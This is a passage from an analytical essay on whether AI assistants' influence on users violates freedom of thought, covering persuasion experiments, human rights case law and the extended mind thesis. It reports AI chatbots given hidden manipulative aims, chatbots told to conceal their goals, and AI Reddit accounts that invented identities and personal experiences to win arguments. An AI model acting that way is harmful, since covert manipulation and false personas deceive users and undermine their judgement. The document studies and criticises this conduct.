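The strongest result comes from warnings during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people in the United States ask an AI for advice on an everyday matter, such as managing money. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing the person towards risky financial decisions. Half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, DISARM put a tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the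 tag highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and explained the aim it might serve.

People without the tags moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim, while people with them moved 3.3. Those with the tags also thought the AI much less ethical and reliable, but fewer than 5% of the 1,927 messages they sent challenged its motives. About 40% showed no resistance, and 28% disputed the content of the advice. People who pushed back more tended to shift less, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

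This protection is not available to users today. In the trial, the AI chose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. The trial therefore shows the effect of near-perfect information about an AI's tactics and aims, which outsiders do not have. A developer might have it for a model it instructed to persuade, but not for a bias the model picked up by accident in training.

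The trial also covered a single session and tested all the features together. Because the interface labeled the chatbot as manipulative, some people may have been reluctant to report that it had changed their minds. The study did not measure this reluctance, which could make the tags look more effective than they were.

Warnings did not help shoppers much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22% of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61% did. Another group used the same kind of chatbot but was told in advance that it would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In that group, 55.5% chose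 a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant difference from the group without warnings. The experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit from warnings, but the reduction was well short of the halving found in politics.

Even with the labels, most people could not say afterwards which books the chatbot had favoured. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have connected the label with bias in the chatbot's advice. Possibly, too, someone looking for a novel has no position to defend and may enjoy a sponsored one. Neither explanation has been tested. The result matters because a personal assistant will probably have many more chances to influence what its user buys than how its user votes.

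### When persuasion corrects a mistake

An assistant can also talk people out of errors. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. After three exchanges, 34.4% of participants who had seen no warning had completely given up the mistaken belief.

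A rule against changing users' beliefs would forbid these conversations. Even the partial shield, which prohibits only steering, might forbid them, because nobody in the study had asked for a correction. A workable rule would have to let an assistant tell a user that a belief is wrong, and someone would then have to decide which beliefs are wrong. That is easier for arithmetic than for rent control (another of the six topics).

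The experiment mainly tested how suspicion of the source affects persuasion. Before the conversation, some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. The strongest version of this warning added political donations and statements by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. It reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of participants who gave up the mistaken belief fell to 22.1%. A milder notice, that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct them, had no effect.

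Everyone talked to the same model, which was instructed to stay truthful. The partisan warning therefore made people less receptive to sound economics, whichever way they were told the model leaned. This is a drawback for a disclosure rule, because a warning that makes users doubt everything leads them to resist correction as well as manipulation. Orchinik and Rand would prefer warnings that make people more discerning, but they have not yet tested whether their own warning weakens persuasion that is good for people.

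### Why the autocomplete warnings failed

Warnings roughly halved the effect of political chatbots, but warnings about biased autocomplete made no difference. One explanation is that people respond more to signs of hostility than to news of a flaw. They ignored the label identifying the chatbot as an AI and the mild notice about bias, but reacted when they learned that an AI might be trying to persuade them or leaned towards their opponents. This explanation fits the political experiments well but not the bookshop, where people knew that the chatbot would promote certain books and mostly went along with it.

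A better explanation may be that conversation lets people act on their suspicion by arguing back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the strongest warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. In the UK experiment, people who knew the chatbot's instructions reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments. Someone using autocomplete has nobody to argue with, because the suggestion appears as part of their own sentence.

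This explanation is untested, because nobody has given people the same warning and the same arguments in both formats. The conversation experiments also don't prove that arguing back caused the resistance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about arguing back only after they had measured opinions, and people who had already decided not to change their minds may have argued more.

Timing seems less important. Live tags had the largest effect, but Orchinik and Rand's warning appeared only once, before the conversation, and some of the autocomplete warnings also appeared before the writing task. If the chance to argue matters most, disclosure will protect people least when the assistant is helping them write, which is also when its influence is hardest to see.

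### Persuasion without consent on Reddit

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, however, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented without consent on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers secretly ran AI accounts there and told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

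*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies and used a language model to choose the best. In one version of the experiment, it also tailored replies to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model inferred from the person's posting history.

In about 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own. In one, it said it worked in tech and had met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts. About 65% of comments appealed to personal experience, which the AI did not have. These figures are approximate because a language model did the counting, and the researchers checked its work most carefully for a different part of the analysis.

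Forum users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the AI accounts reportedly received between 6 and 12 each. The released comments cannot show how many of those people would have changed their minds anyway. But the complaint against the experiment barely depends on that number, because these users had invited persuasion by other people and had not agreed to let software profile them or invent a life story to win the argument. Readers have no way to check a stranger's life story as they could a statistic.

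The simple AI label would have been useful on Reddit, where users had no reason to suspect a machine. It might not have made the arguments less convincing, but it would have let people choose not to argue with a machine. The label failed in the UK experiment because people already knew what they were talking to, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr limit their finding to direct conversations with a chatbot. Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure alone is enough, and want independent audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

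## When influence on a mind violates freedom of thought

Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the Zurich researchers for the way they tried to change people's minds, but a newspaper columnist who changed just as many would not draw that criticism. A claim based on freedom of thought needs a legal rule that explains the difference. Neither the treaties nor the courts provide a clear one, so lawyers and philosophers have proposed their own tests.

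### A right without exceptions

A human rights court normally asks whether the state interfered with a right and, if so, whether it had a good enough reason. A government can offer such a reason for banning a dangerous religious ritual, but no reason can justify interfering with thought itself. *General comment No. 22* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states that the article "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought. The protection continues during a national emergency, when states may suspend many other rights, and it covers thought "on all matters", not only religion.

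One reason for this strictness is that a thought generally harms nobody until the thinker acts on it, and the state can then deal with the act. The drafters of the Universal Declaration also had recent history in mind. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the UN General Assembly, notes that they pointed to the suppression of dissidents, scientists and "free thinkers". René Cassin, the French delegate, called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights".

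Without a second stage, a court must settle all the difficult questions in the first. A teacher who convinces her pupils that the earth goes round the sun has changed their minds. A court could not excuse this on the grounds that she was right or that children need to learn science. It would have to find that her teaching did not interfere with their freedom of thought at all. The same applies to an advertisement or a sermon. A right without exceptions therefore has to be narrow, or it would make much of ordinary life illegal. *What is thought, or what should it be?* (Ligthart, 2025) adds the examples of compulsory schooling, forced psychiatric treatment and the duty of witnesses to tell a court what they remember.

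Another option would be to give up the absolute protection. The American Convention on Human Rights puts thought and expression into a single article, and Shaheed reads it as allowing limits on both. *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025) considers this question for the right in general. But a wider right of this kind would protect users less strongly, because whoever influenced them could argue that the influence served a good purpose.

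### Coercion, modification and manipulation

Shaheed, who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote the first detailed account of the right within the UN system. He proposes that it has four attributes:

1. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts.
2. Nobody may punish people for their thoughts, whether real or inferred.
3. Nobody may alter people's thoughts by impermissible means.
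4. States should create conditions in which people can think freely, for instance through education and access to information.

The dispute over an assistant's values is mainly about impermissible alteration, which Shaheed divides into coercion, modification and manipulation. Coercion means force or threats. The Human Rights Committee also counts policies that pressure people to change their beliefs by restricting their access to schooling, medical care or jobs, even when the pressure is unintended. Modification means changing the brain directly, for example with drugs or electrical stimulation, without free and informed consent. Manipulation works through a person's own psychology and takes control of it.

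A claim against an assistant that recommends or rewrites things would have to rest on manipulation, because the assistant does not threaten its user or act directly on the brain. Manipulation is the category with the weakest legal basis. Article 18 expressly forbids coercion in matters of religion or belief, but the case for banning manipulation comes from what Shaheed calls a "growing body of legal scholarship".

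Shaheed suggests four questions for telling manipulation from legitimate influence. Did the person freely consent, knowing what was involved? Would a reasonable person have noticed the intended influence? Did the influencer use greater power to promote one narrative and exclude others? And did the influence cause harm, or was it meant to? A court would weigh the answers case by case. As with mental integrity, scholars disagree about whether harm is necessary. He adds that influence that undermines rational decision-making may violate the right even if it leads people to something widely regarded as good. On that view, a developer could not excuse covert steering by showing that its assistant led people towards the truth.

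Ordinary persuasion does not violate freedom of thought. The drafters of the Covenant said that coercion did not include "moral or intellectual persuasion". ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on AI from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, concludes that the right gives nobody immunity from other people's thoughts.

There is less agreement on what lies between persuasion and coercion. In a text published by Doughty Street Chambers, the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre reads the right to freedom of thought as including freedom from manipulation of the "conscious or subconscious mind". *Enslaving minds* (2025) finds the appeal to manipulation unpersuasive and instead explores exploitation, a concept that already underlies absolute prohibitions in human rights law. A company that made money from a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot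 might well be exploiting that user. It would be much harder to describe a political lean in the training data as exploitation.

### Which thoughts count, and how serious the interference must be

Lawyers can narrow the right by limiting either the thoughts it covers or the kinds of interference it forbids. Ligthart, a Dutch legal scholar, prefers to start with the thoughts. He relies on the European Court of Human Rights, which has often said that Article 9 of the European Convention, the counterpart of Article 18, covers only views of "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Political and philosophical convictions would normally qualify, but a preference for tea over coffee would not. If a chatbot talked someone into choosing a sponsored novel, that would presumably fall outside the right, whatever methods it used.

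Bublitz objects that the Court developed this formula in cases about how people act on their beliefs. He argues that someone who claims an exemption from military service should have to show a serious conviction, but that there is no such reason to be strict about thoughts that stay in the head. Ligthart replies that the Court explicitly applies the formula to "freedom of thought", and that Article 9 protects thought only as something inward. He accepts that the Court has never used the formula to decide a case about inner thought, and that there may be good reasons for a broader rule.

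A threshold for thoughts is a problem when applied to AI assistants because it favours opinions people have already settled. The autocomplete suggestions often arrived before the writer had worked out what to say. A person's half-formed view on fracking may not be cogent or cohesive enough for the right to protect, and an assistant could shape that view as it forms.

Bublitz would have freedom of thought protect a wide range of thoughts, but only against serious interference. Ligthart finds this approach promising and compares it with the absolute ban on torture and inhuman treatment. The European Court applies that ban only above a "minimum level of severity", which depends on the treatment, the victim and the circumstances. Milder treatment can still breach the right to private life, but under that right the state may try to justify it.

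In a book chapter also called *Freedom of thought*, Ligthart and van de Pol (2025) adapt this approach to the mind by proposing three factors: the mental effects of the interference and the method that produced them, the victim's vulnerability, and the context. In the ODIHR brief's more detailed account, a court would ask how severe the effect was, whether the method resembled brainwashing or indoctrination, whether it bypassed or weakened the person's control over their own thoughts, and how much control they kept afterwards. Children, prisoners and people with mental disabilities would get more protection, and so might employees, because of their employer's power over them.

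These factors are sensible, but they have no set weights. Two courts could apply the same list and reach opposite results if one gave the most weight to method and the other to severity.

### Bypassing a person's judgement

The philosopher J. Adam Carter argues in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation* (2020) that giving you a belief or desire that is not truly your own violates your freedom of thought. In his view, an attitude is not truly your own if you acquired it in a way that bypassed your own faculties and you cannot easily give it up or weaken it. He also considers it a violation to erase or block an attitude of your own in a way that bypasses your faculties.

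Carter's examples concern Otto, a man with a failing memory who has agreed to a brain implant that stores his calendar. Carter assumes that the stored entries count as Otto's beliefs. In one example, a software update adds national holidays to the calendar without Otto's knowledge. Carter calls this a violation because Otto's judgement played no part, though the change would clearly be too minor to count as one under a test of severity. The second condition also seems to require that Otto be unable to just delete the dates, and Carter does not explain why he couldn't.

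Two other examples are closer to an AI assistant. In one, Otto accepts an update but has far too little time to find out what it does. The update inserts suggestions chosen by an algorithm, and he loses track of which plans are his own. Carter counts this as partial bypassing because Otto had no suitable opportunity to use his judgement. In the other, Otto knowingly buys a device that connects pieces of information for him and offers the results as suggestions. The device prevents insights he would otherwise have reached by himself. Carter considers this a violation even though nobody designed the device to prevent them.

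That last conclusion is too broad. A colleague who blurts out the answer to a puzzle also prevents you from finding it yourself, and no court would treat that as a breach of an absolute right. Carter is more cautious elsewhere, saying that holograms that show passers-by personalised advertisements only nudge people, who remain free not to accept the message.

Carter presents his two conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so an influence that does not meet them might still violate freedom of thought for another reason. The test can therefore support a user's claim, but a company could not rely on it as a defence.

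### Persuaders with power over their listeners

Judges have had to separate fair from unfair persuasion in cases about religion. Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine another person's religious beliefs by certain means, including fraud and taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". In 1986, Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, and his wife called on a woman whose husband was the cantor of the local Orthodox church. The husband told the police, who arrested the couple. *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in the case, records that the police arrested Kokkinakis more than sixty times for trying to convert people.

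In Kokkinakis v. Greece, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man convicted of proselytism. It held that religious freedom includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, and found that the Greek courts had repeated the statute's words without explaining what was improper about his methods. But the Court accepted that a state may punish "improper proselytism", such as offering material advantages or applying improper pressure to win converts. Dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They contrasted "open and straightforward teaching" with the use of false pretexts to enter somebody's home.

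Five years later, in *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights applied the distinction to three air force officers who belonged to a Pentecostal church and had tried to convert airmen under their command and several civilians. According to the Greek military court, one officer raised religion with an airman more than fifty times and concealed his own membership of the church.

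The European Court found no evidence of threats or inducements, but it let the convictions concerning the airmen stand because a junior serviceman may find it hard to rebuff a superior or walk away from the conversation. The pressure counted even if it "was not consciously applied". One airman had testified that he started the discussions himself and felt no pressure, but the Greek judges had not believed him, and the Court deferred to them.

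The Court reached the opposite result for the civilians. One woman had approached the officers in distress while her marriage was breaking down. But she later cut all ties with the church, and the Court took this as a sign that the officers had not put improper pressure on her.

For AI assistants too, influence can be improper without anyone intending it, so a developer could not rely entirely on having meant no harm. It also matters a great deal whether the listener can leave. However, these cases were about whether Greece could punish the persuaders, and the Court did not decide whether the airmen could have brought their own claim. Larissis would therefore help a government defend a law banning covert steering much more than it would help a user who wants a court to impose such a ban where no law exists.

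### The American cases and the shortage of others

The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not mention freedom of thought, but the Supreme Court has protected it in cases about speech. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the children of Jehovah's Witnesses had refused to salute the flag at school. The Court ruled that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion or force people to profess it. Schools could still encourage patriotism by teaching history, but they could not replace that slow process with a compulsory ritual.

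*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) began when police searched a man's house for evidence of illegal betting and found obscene films. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction for possessing them, because the Constitution does not give government "the power to control men's minds". The judgment deals with open compulsion by the state, not with subtle influence or influence by a private company.

There is little other case law. More than a hundred national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, but Shaheed found only one possible case in which the Human Rights Committee had examined it as a separate right. That case concerned a South Korean prison system that offered inmates privileges for changing their political opinions. The European Court also tends to decide such complaints under other rights, but Ligthart notes that it has said an intention to vote for a particular party is a thought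 within the forum internum. No court mentioned in these works has ruled on whether an AI system violated a user's freedom of thought.

### Autocomplete, argument and refusal

Suppose three people bring freedom-of-thought claims. One used autocomplete that a company had secretly set to favour one side of a political question. Another asked a chatbot about rent control, and the chatbot openly argued against the policy. A third asked an assistant for help making a nerve agent, and the assistant refused.

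| Test | Covertly biased autocomplete | Open argument in a chat | Refusal to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheed's four questions | Possible violation: hidden, and without informed consent | No, if the assistant's aim is clear | No |
| Ligthart and van de Pol's factors | Method counts for a violation, severity against | Unlikely for most adults | No |
| Carter's two conditions | Partial bypassing, but perhaps easy to shed | Unlikely | No |
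| European proselytism cases | Unlikely if the user can stop using it | No | No |
| *Barnette* and *Stanley* | Only if the state imposed the bias | Only if the state imposed the argument | Only if the state ordered the refusal |

The autocomplete user has the best case for claiming a violation of freedom of thought. Most participants in the experiments thought the suggestions were balanced, so they could hardly have consented to the bias. *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on freedom of thought, argues that covert influence online undermines mental autonomy, and biased autocomplete is a good example. The user's experience also resembles that of Otto, who could no longer tell his own plans from the algorithm's.

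The similarity is incomplete. A writer reads each suggestion and decides whether to use it, so she still exercises judgement even if she doesn't know about the bias. Warnings and explanations did not reduce the shift in opinion, which suggests that people found it hard to resist, but nobody tested how easily they could change their minds back later. The average shift was also under half a point, which is much milder than brainwashing, so a court that required a severe effect would probably reject the claim.

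The claim would be stronger if the user were a child, or an employee whose company made her write with the assistant every day. Like the airmen in Larissis, the employee could not easily stop. For an adult who chose the product, a better legal basis would be the right to private life, which can protect mental integrity without requiring such a severe effect. However, a court could then weigh the company's reasons.

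The drafters meant to allow persuasion by open argument, and Kokkinakis won the right to practise it on a stranger's doorstep. Chatbots make far more claims than a person can check, so a user might say that she had no suitable opportunity to judge them. But she can end the conversation, and most of the measured effect had disappeared within a year. The persuasion must be open, however. Several of the persuasive chatbots in the experiments had instructions to hide their aim, and their users could make some of the same arguments as the autocomplete user.

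Refusal is the easiest case. A user who asks about nerve agents and gets no answer has the same beliefs and desires as before, so under all of these tests the refusal does not interfere with thought. The right's absolute character is therefore not a problem for harm limits, because the developer has no interference to justify by showing that the limits save lives.

The best counterargument is that people need information to think. Shaheed quotes a former judge of the European Court who held that an ill-informed person "cannot think freely", and he reports that some campaigners regard drug prohibition as censorship of certain thoughts. These arguments are aimed at states, which can cut off a whole population. A user whose assistant refuses can still go to a library or try another assistant. If a government ordered every assistant to refuse questions about an opposition party, *Stanley* would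 be much more relevant. Even in *Stanley*, the Supreme Court accepted that there might be compelling reasons to punish possession of material that could endanger the country.

An assistant that writes speeches for gun control but declines to write any against it promotes one narrative to the exclusion of others, which is one of Shaheed's signs of manipulation. This pattern would steer the user even though each refusal on its own does not interfere with the user's thinking.

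### Small influences on millions of people

The tests may produce these results because they were written with other dangers in mind. Carter was writing about brain implants, Ligthart and van de Pol about neurotechnology in criminal justice, and the European judges about officers and airmen. Each test measures how badly somebody has treated one person's mind. If an assistant with ten million users persuaded one in a hundred to switch sides in a referendum, it would change 100,000 votes without doing anything severe to any one user.

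None of those voters could easily prove that the assistant influenced them, either. Experiments detect influence by comparing the averages of large groups. A woman who changed her mind while using the assistant cannot show that she would have kept her original view without it. There could therefore be strong evidence that the assistant affected the electorate, even if no individual voter could prove a claim.

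Shaheed takes influence on this scale seriously. He cites experiments in which biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. He also reports that Spain's Constitutional Court saw political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to small groups, as a threat to "ideological freedom". But a large audience alone cannot make an influence unlawful. A national newspaper also persuades millions of people slightly, and it is free to do so. Unlike autocomplete users, newspaper readers know they are reading someone else's opinion.

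The duty of states to create good conditions for thought suits this problem better than the ban on altering thoughts. It does not require an identifiable victim, so a government could act on evidence of average effects across users. The ODIHR brief recommends human rights impact assessments throughout an AI system's life, and these could measure which way an assistant shifts its users' thinking. However, this duty is much less certain in law than the ban, and Shaheed says it is unclear what the duty would involve.

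Such a duty could also be dangerous. Some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that governments would use it to justify controlling information. In the Kokkinakis case, Judge Martens of the European Court of Human Rights called the Greek law a "dangerous instrument for repressing heterodox minorities", because it let the authorities decide which persuasion was improper. Officials who could decide which leanings in an AI assistant distort public thinking would have similar discretion. They might ignore a popular assistant with mainstream opinions and go after one that a small church built for its members.

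## Whether an AI assistant can count as part of its user's mind

The legal tests for manipulation treat an assistant as something outside the user that acts on her mind. If the assistant were part of her mind, she would not have to show that it had manipulated her. She could object to any change the developer made to it, much as she could object to a surgeon who altered her memory without asking. O'Brien's argument that computers should be as free as thought depends on the extended mind thesis, the idea that a tool can be part of its user's mind, which is best known through the example of a man with a notebook.

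### Otto and his notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape for them, most people would call the process thinking. Clark and Chalmers concluded that using the button is thinking too, because the main difference is where it happens. They called their general rule the parity principle: a process outside the head counts as mental if people would readily call it mental inside the head.

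They then applied this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a twin whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that he and Otto have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

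Few objects would count as part of a person's mind under the conditions that Clark later set out, which Matilda Carter (2025) summarises in *Relational equality for extended minds*. The person must use the resource routinely, have its information available whenever they need it, and accept it more or less automatically. Otto, for example, does not check his notebook as he might check a doubtful news report. Occasional interruptions don't disqualify a resource, since sleep and drink interrupt the brain as well.

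### From damaged property to assault

*The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (Carter and Palermos, 2016) applies the thesis to the law of assault. It cites a British precedent that bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties", and defines assault as intentional harm to any part of a person that has this role. On this definition, if a laptop has become such a part, deliberately scrambling its files is assault as well as property damage. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* similarly quotes Chalmers as calling the theft of a smartphone "more akin to assault". *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds* (Chatterjee, 2026) goes further and compares unauthorised reading of such a device to compelled speech or self-incrimination.

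These are proposals for changing the law. Palermos, in Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), calls the change "highly contentious". Assault also fits poorly with most of what developers do, because Carter and Palermos require intentional harm and an ordinary update is meant to improve the product. The right to mental integrity fits better, at least when defined to cover any alteration of the mind without consent. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold apply this reasoning to AI. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, quotes their view that manufacturers would need informed consent for every update or discontinuation, because changing the software would be comparable to changing the brain.

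The thesis could also work against users. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate. Much of the blame falls on the developer if the system is a tool, but the biased decisions are Janet's if it is part of her mind. Similarly, the man whose assistant reversed his post on gun control could no longer say that someone else's product had misrepresented him, because the assistant would be part of him.

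### A notebook or an adviser

Someone who opens the same assistant for every letter and every decision easily meets the condition of routine use. But an assistant is less reliably available than a notebook. Bye and Kuhlmann point out that companies cap how much people can use their assistants, and that when a conversation grows too long, the software may end it or replace the earlier part with a summary. Stored memory does not fully solve this, because it keeps a profile of the user but loses much of the user's work with the assistant.

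Whether people trust an assistant automatically depends on the task. The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues rarely edited the AI's version of their paragraph, which looks a lot like Otto's reliance on his notebook. People who argue with a chatbot about rent control don't trust it in this way. Requiring automatic trust would be awkward for the law, because it would protect a credulous user's assistant but not that of a careful user who checks every answer. A warning that taught people to be sceptical would also stop the assistant from counting as part of their minds.

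Otto also wrote every entry in his notebook. An assistant produces sentences its user has never seen, including objections to her plans, and may start tasks by itself. It also runs on a company's computers. It therefore resembles an adviser, such as an accountant, whom most people would not consider part of their mind.

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) explains Hernández-Orallo and Vold's concept of an "AI extender", a system that gives its user a new mental ability but does not act autonomously. An example is a navigation app that a taxi driver always has on and rarely questions. Without it, she could hardly find her way around the city. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A who has absorbed an extender E, and A+E for two agents who work together. A tool that finishes sentences could count as A[E]. An assistant that negotiates with a landlord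 and advises its user to reject the lease is much closer to A+E. Since one product can do both, whether it counts as part of its user's mind will often depend on how that person is using it.

Palermos and Carter require continuous two-way interaction, in which the person and the device each keep changing what the other does. They argue that the two then form a single system, because nobody can separate their contributions. A phone number saved on a SIM card fails this test because the owner only looks it up. An assistant that helps somebody draft an essay over twenty rounds passes. Under Clark's conditions, these results could easily be reversed, since people trust a saved number automatically and may argue over every line of a draft. Palermos and Carter's test also has trouble separating tools from advisers, because a long conversation with a human adviser involves continuous two-way interaction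 too.

Critics reject the thesis at a more basic level. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that attaching something to a thinker does not make it part of the thinking. Robert Rupert thinks states inside and outside the head are so different that a category covering both explains little. He prefers to say that tools influence a mind that stays inside the body. In *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* (2026), Capriati objects that information on a phone is already in words or images that anyone can copy, whereas thoughts may never fit completely into language. Capriati doubts that the law should treat tampering with a device like altering a mind through torture, and concludes that "we are not what we write, paint, or play".

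Someone could accept the extended mind thesis and still agree with Capriati about the law. If a thief tears a page out of Otto's notebook, a photocopy can replace it, but a damaged brain can't be restored from a copy. That is a good reason to punish the two acts differently, even if both remove a belief.

### Protection for the device and from the device

In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) leave open whether the extended mind thesis is true and ask what the right to mental integrity would cover if it were. Suppose someone tears the page with the museum's address out of Otto's notebook just after he says he wants to go there. If the thesis is true, and altering Inga's brain to disrupt her memory would infringe her right to mental integrity, then tearing out the page would infringe Otto's. Tampering with a smartphone could then violate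 mental integrity as directly as a brain device could.

The right would also protect some devices. Tesink and colleagues discuss patient R, who had a brain implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. After several years, the manufacturer ran into financial difficulties and made her have it removed, which caused her lasting distress. If the mind is only in the brain, the removal wronged her by causing that distress, but if the implant had become part of her mind, removing it infringed the right even before she suffered.

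Tesink and colleagues accept that, on this reasoning, prison could infringe mental integrity just by separating people from their phones. They consider only physical changes to whatever realises a mental state, and leave aside persuasion. A developer that replaces the model behind an assistant makes such a physical change, on its own servers. If the assistant were part of the user's mind, the update would need a justification even if it improved the assistant.

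A device can also be closely tied to a person and bad for her. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, compares two epilepsy patients, R and S, who had the same kind of implant. R, Rita Leggett, had accepted her epilepsy and came to feel that the device was part of her. S had always behaved as if she were not epileptic, and the device's constant warnings made her feel ill and out of control. Both implants were physically close to the brain, interacted with it continuously and played a large part in the patient's mental life. Cassinadri concludes that the right to mental integrity covers such a device only if the person also experiences it as part of herself and can judge whether it serves her own values and aims.

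He therefore proposes two layers of protection. The right gives priority to the biological person, protecting her against harmful influences that bypass her reasoning, including influences from the device itself. Protecting the device against outside interference is secondary. The device's moral status comes entirely from the person who uses it, so a device that manipulates her undermines the reason for protecting it.

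This order makes sense for AI assistants because a company that secretly biased an assistant could not cite the user's dependence on it as a reason to keep the bias. But Cassinadri's conditions would probably exclude many current assistants. Most people who used the biased autocomplete thought it was balanced, so they could not judge whether it served their values. His version of the right also requires mental harm, meaning suffering or the loss of a mental ability. A mild political lean would seldom cause either, although he would still allow a claim under cognitive liberty if the influence were significant.

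### Values at the start and changes made later

Even if an assistant becomes part of its user's mind, it cannot be part of it on the first day. Clowes and colleagues describe an app that takes weeks to learn and becomes part of the mind only when the user has mastered it. Training values into an assistant before the user starts using it therefore does not alter an extended mind, but changing the assistant a year later could.

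This distinction weakens the case for a full shield. People who call the assistant part of the mind want to keep the developer's values out of it, but their argument protects whatever was in the assistant when the user came to depend on it, including those values. If the user had adopted an assistant that leaned towards gun control, she might have a claim against the developer for removing that lean. A developer that discovered a new way people could misuse its model might also need every user's consent before making the model refuse such requests.

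Only a later change to an assistant can alter an extended mind, but its initial values can still wrong the user in other ways. They may change what she believes in her own head, as the biased autocomplete did, and she can object to that without any theory of extended minds. She may also discover them too late. Matilda Carter argues that anyone with an extended mind has an interest in "extended mental authenticity", meaning that the parts outside the head should neither be nor become something the person would deeply reject on reflection. A hidden bias that a user discovers after two years could fail that standard even if the developer had changed nothing.

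Memory makes the line less clear. An assistant that remembers what its user tells it changes a little with every conversation. She supplies the information herself, but the developer decides how the assistant uses it. In the audit of Grok, a user's apparent views on abortion affected the answer to a question about guns. A user could experience that as a change in the assistant even though the model and its instructions had stayed the same.

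### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI later made a very large change when it retired GPT-4o in 2026, and many users protested. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, the protesters said they had not been confused about what they were talking to and that something in the interaction mattered to them. Commentators treated the protests as evidence of dangerous dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann mainly object to the commentators' reaction, and they do not call the retirement itself a violation of rights.

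When people rely on a system to think, they experience limits on the system as limits on their thinking. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that such limits infringe cognitive liberty, and that whoever imposes them must justify them in proportion to what the user loses. They believe this holds even if the assistant only supports the user's thinking from outside, so their argument does not depend on the extended mind thesis. They want companies to keep a public register of changes to their models and to how conversations work, with the evidence behind each change. They also want users to be able to challenge a restriction and get the reasons for it.

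The users affected by GPT-4o's retirement cannot all have lost part of their minds. Someone who used it for recipes lost a convenience, but someone who had worked through every important decision with it for a year, and generally accepted what it told her, has a serious case under Clark's conditions that it was part of her mind. If she is right, the reasoning of Tesink and colleagues makes the retirement an infringement in itself, like the removal of patient R's implant. She could replace what she lost more easily than patient R, whose seizures again came without warning, because she could turn to another model, though many users evidently did not regard it as the same.

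On Cassinadri's view, GPT-4o's effect on her would also matter. If it had helped her to think and act by her own values, losing it could be a mental harm. If it had been reinforcing a delusion, protecting the biological person would come first and could justify taking the model away. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that the user is often the best person to judge whether an assistant is helping. That is plausible when the question is how well a conversation helps the user think, but less convincing when it is about manipulation, which users can easily miss.

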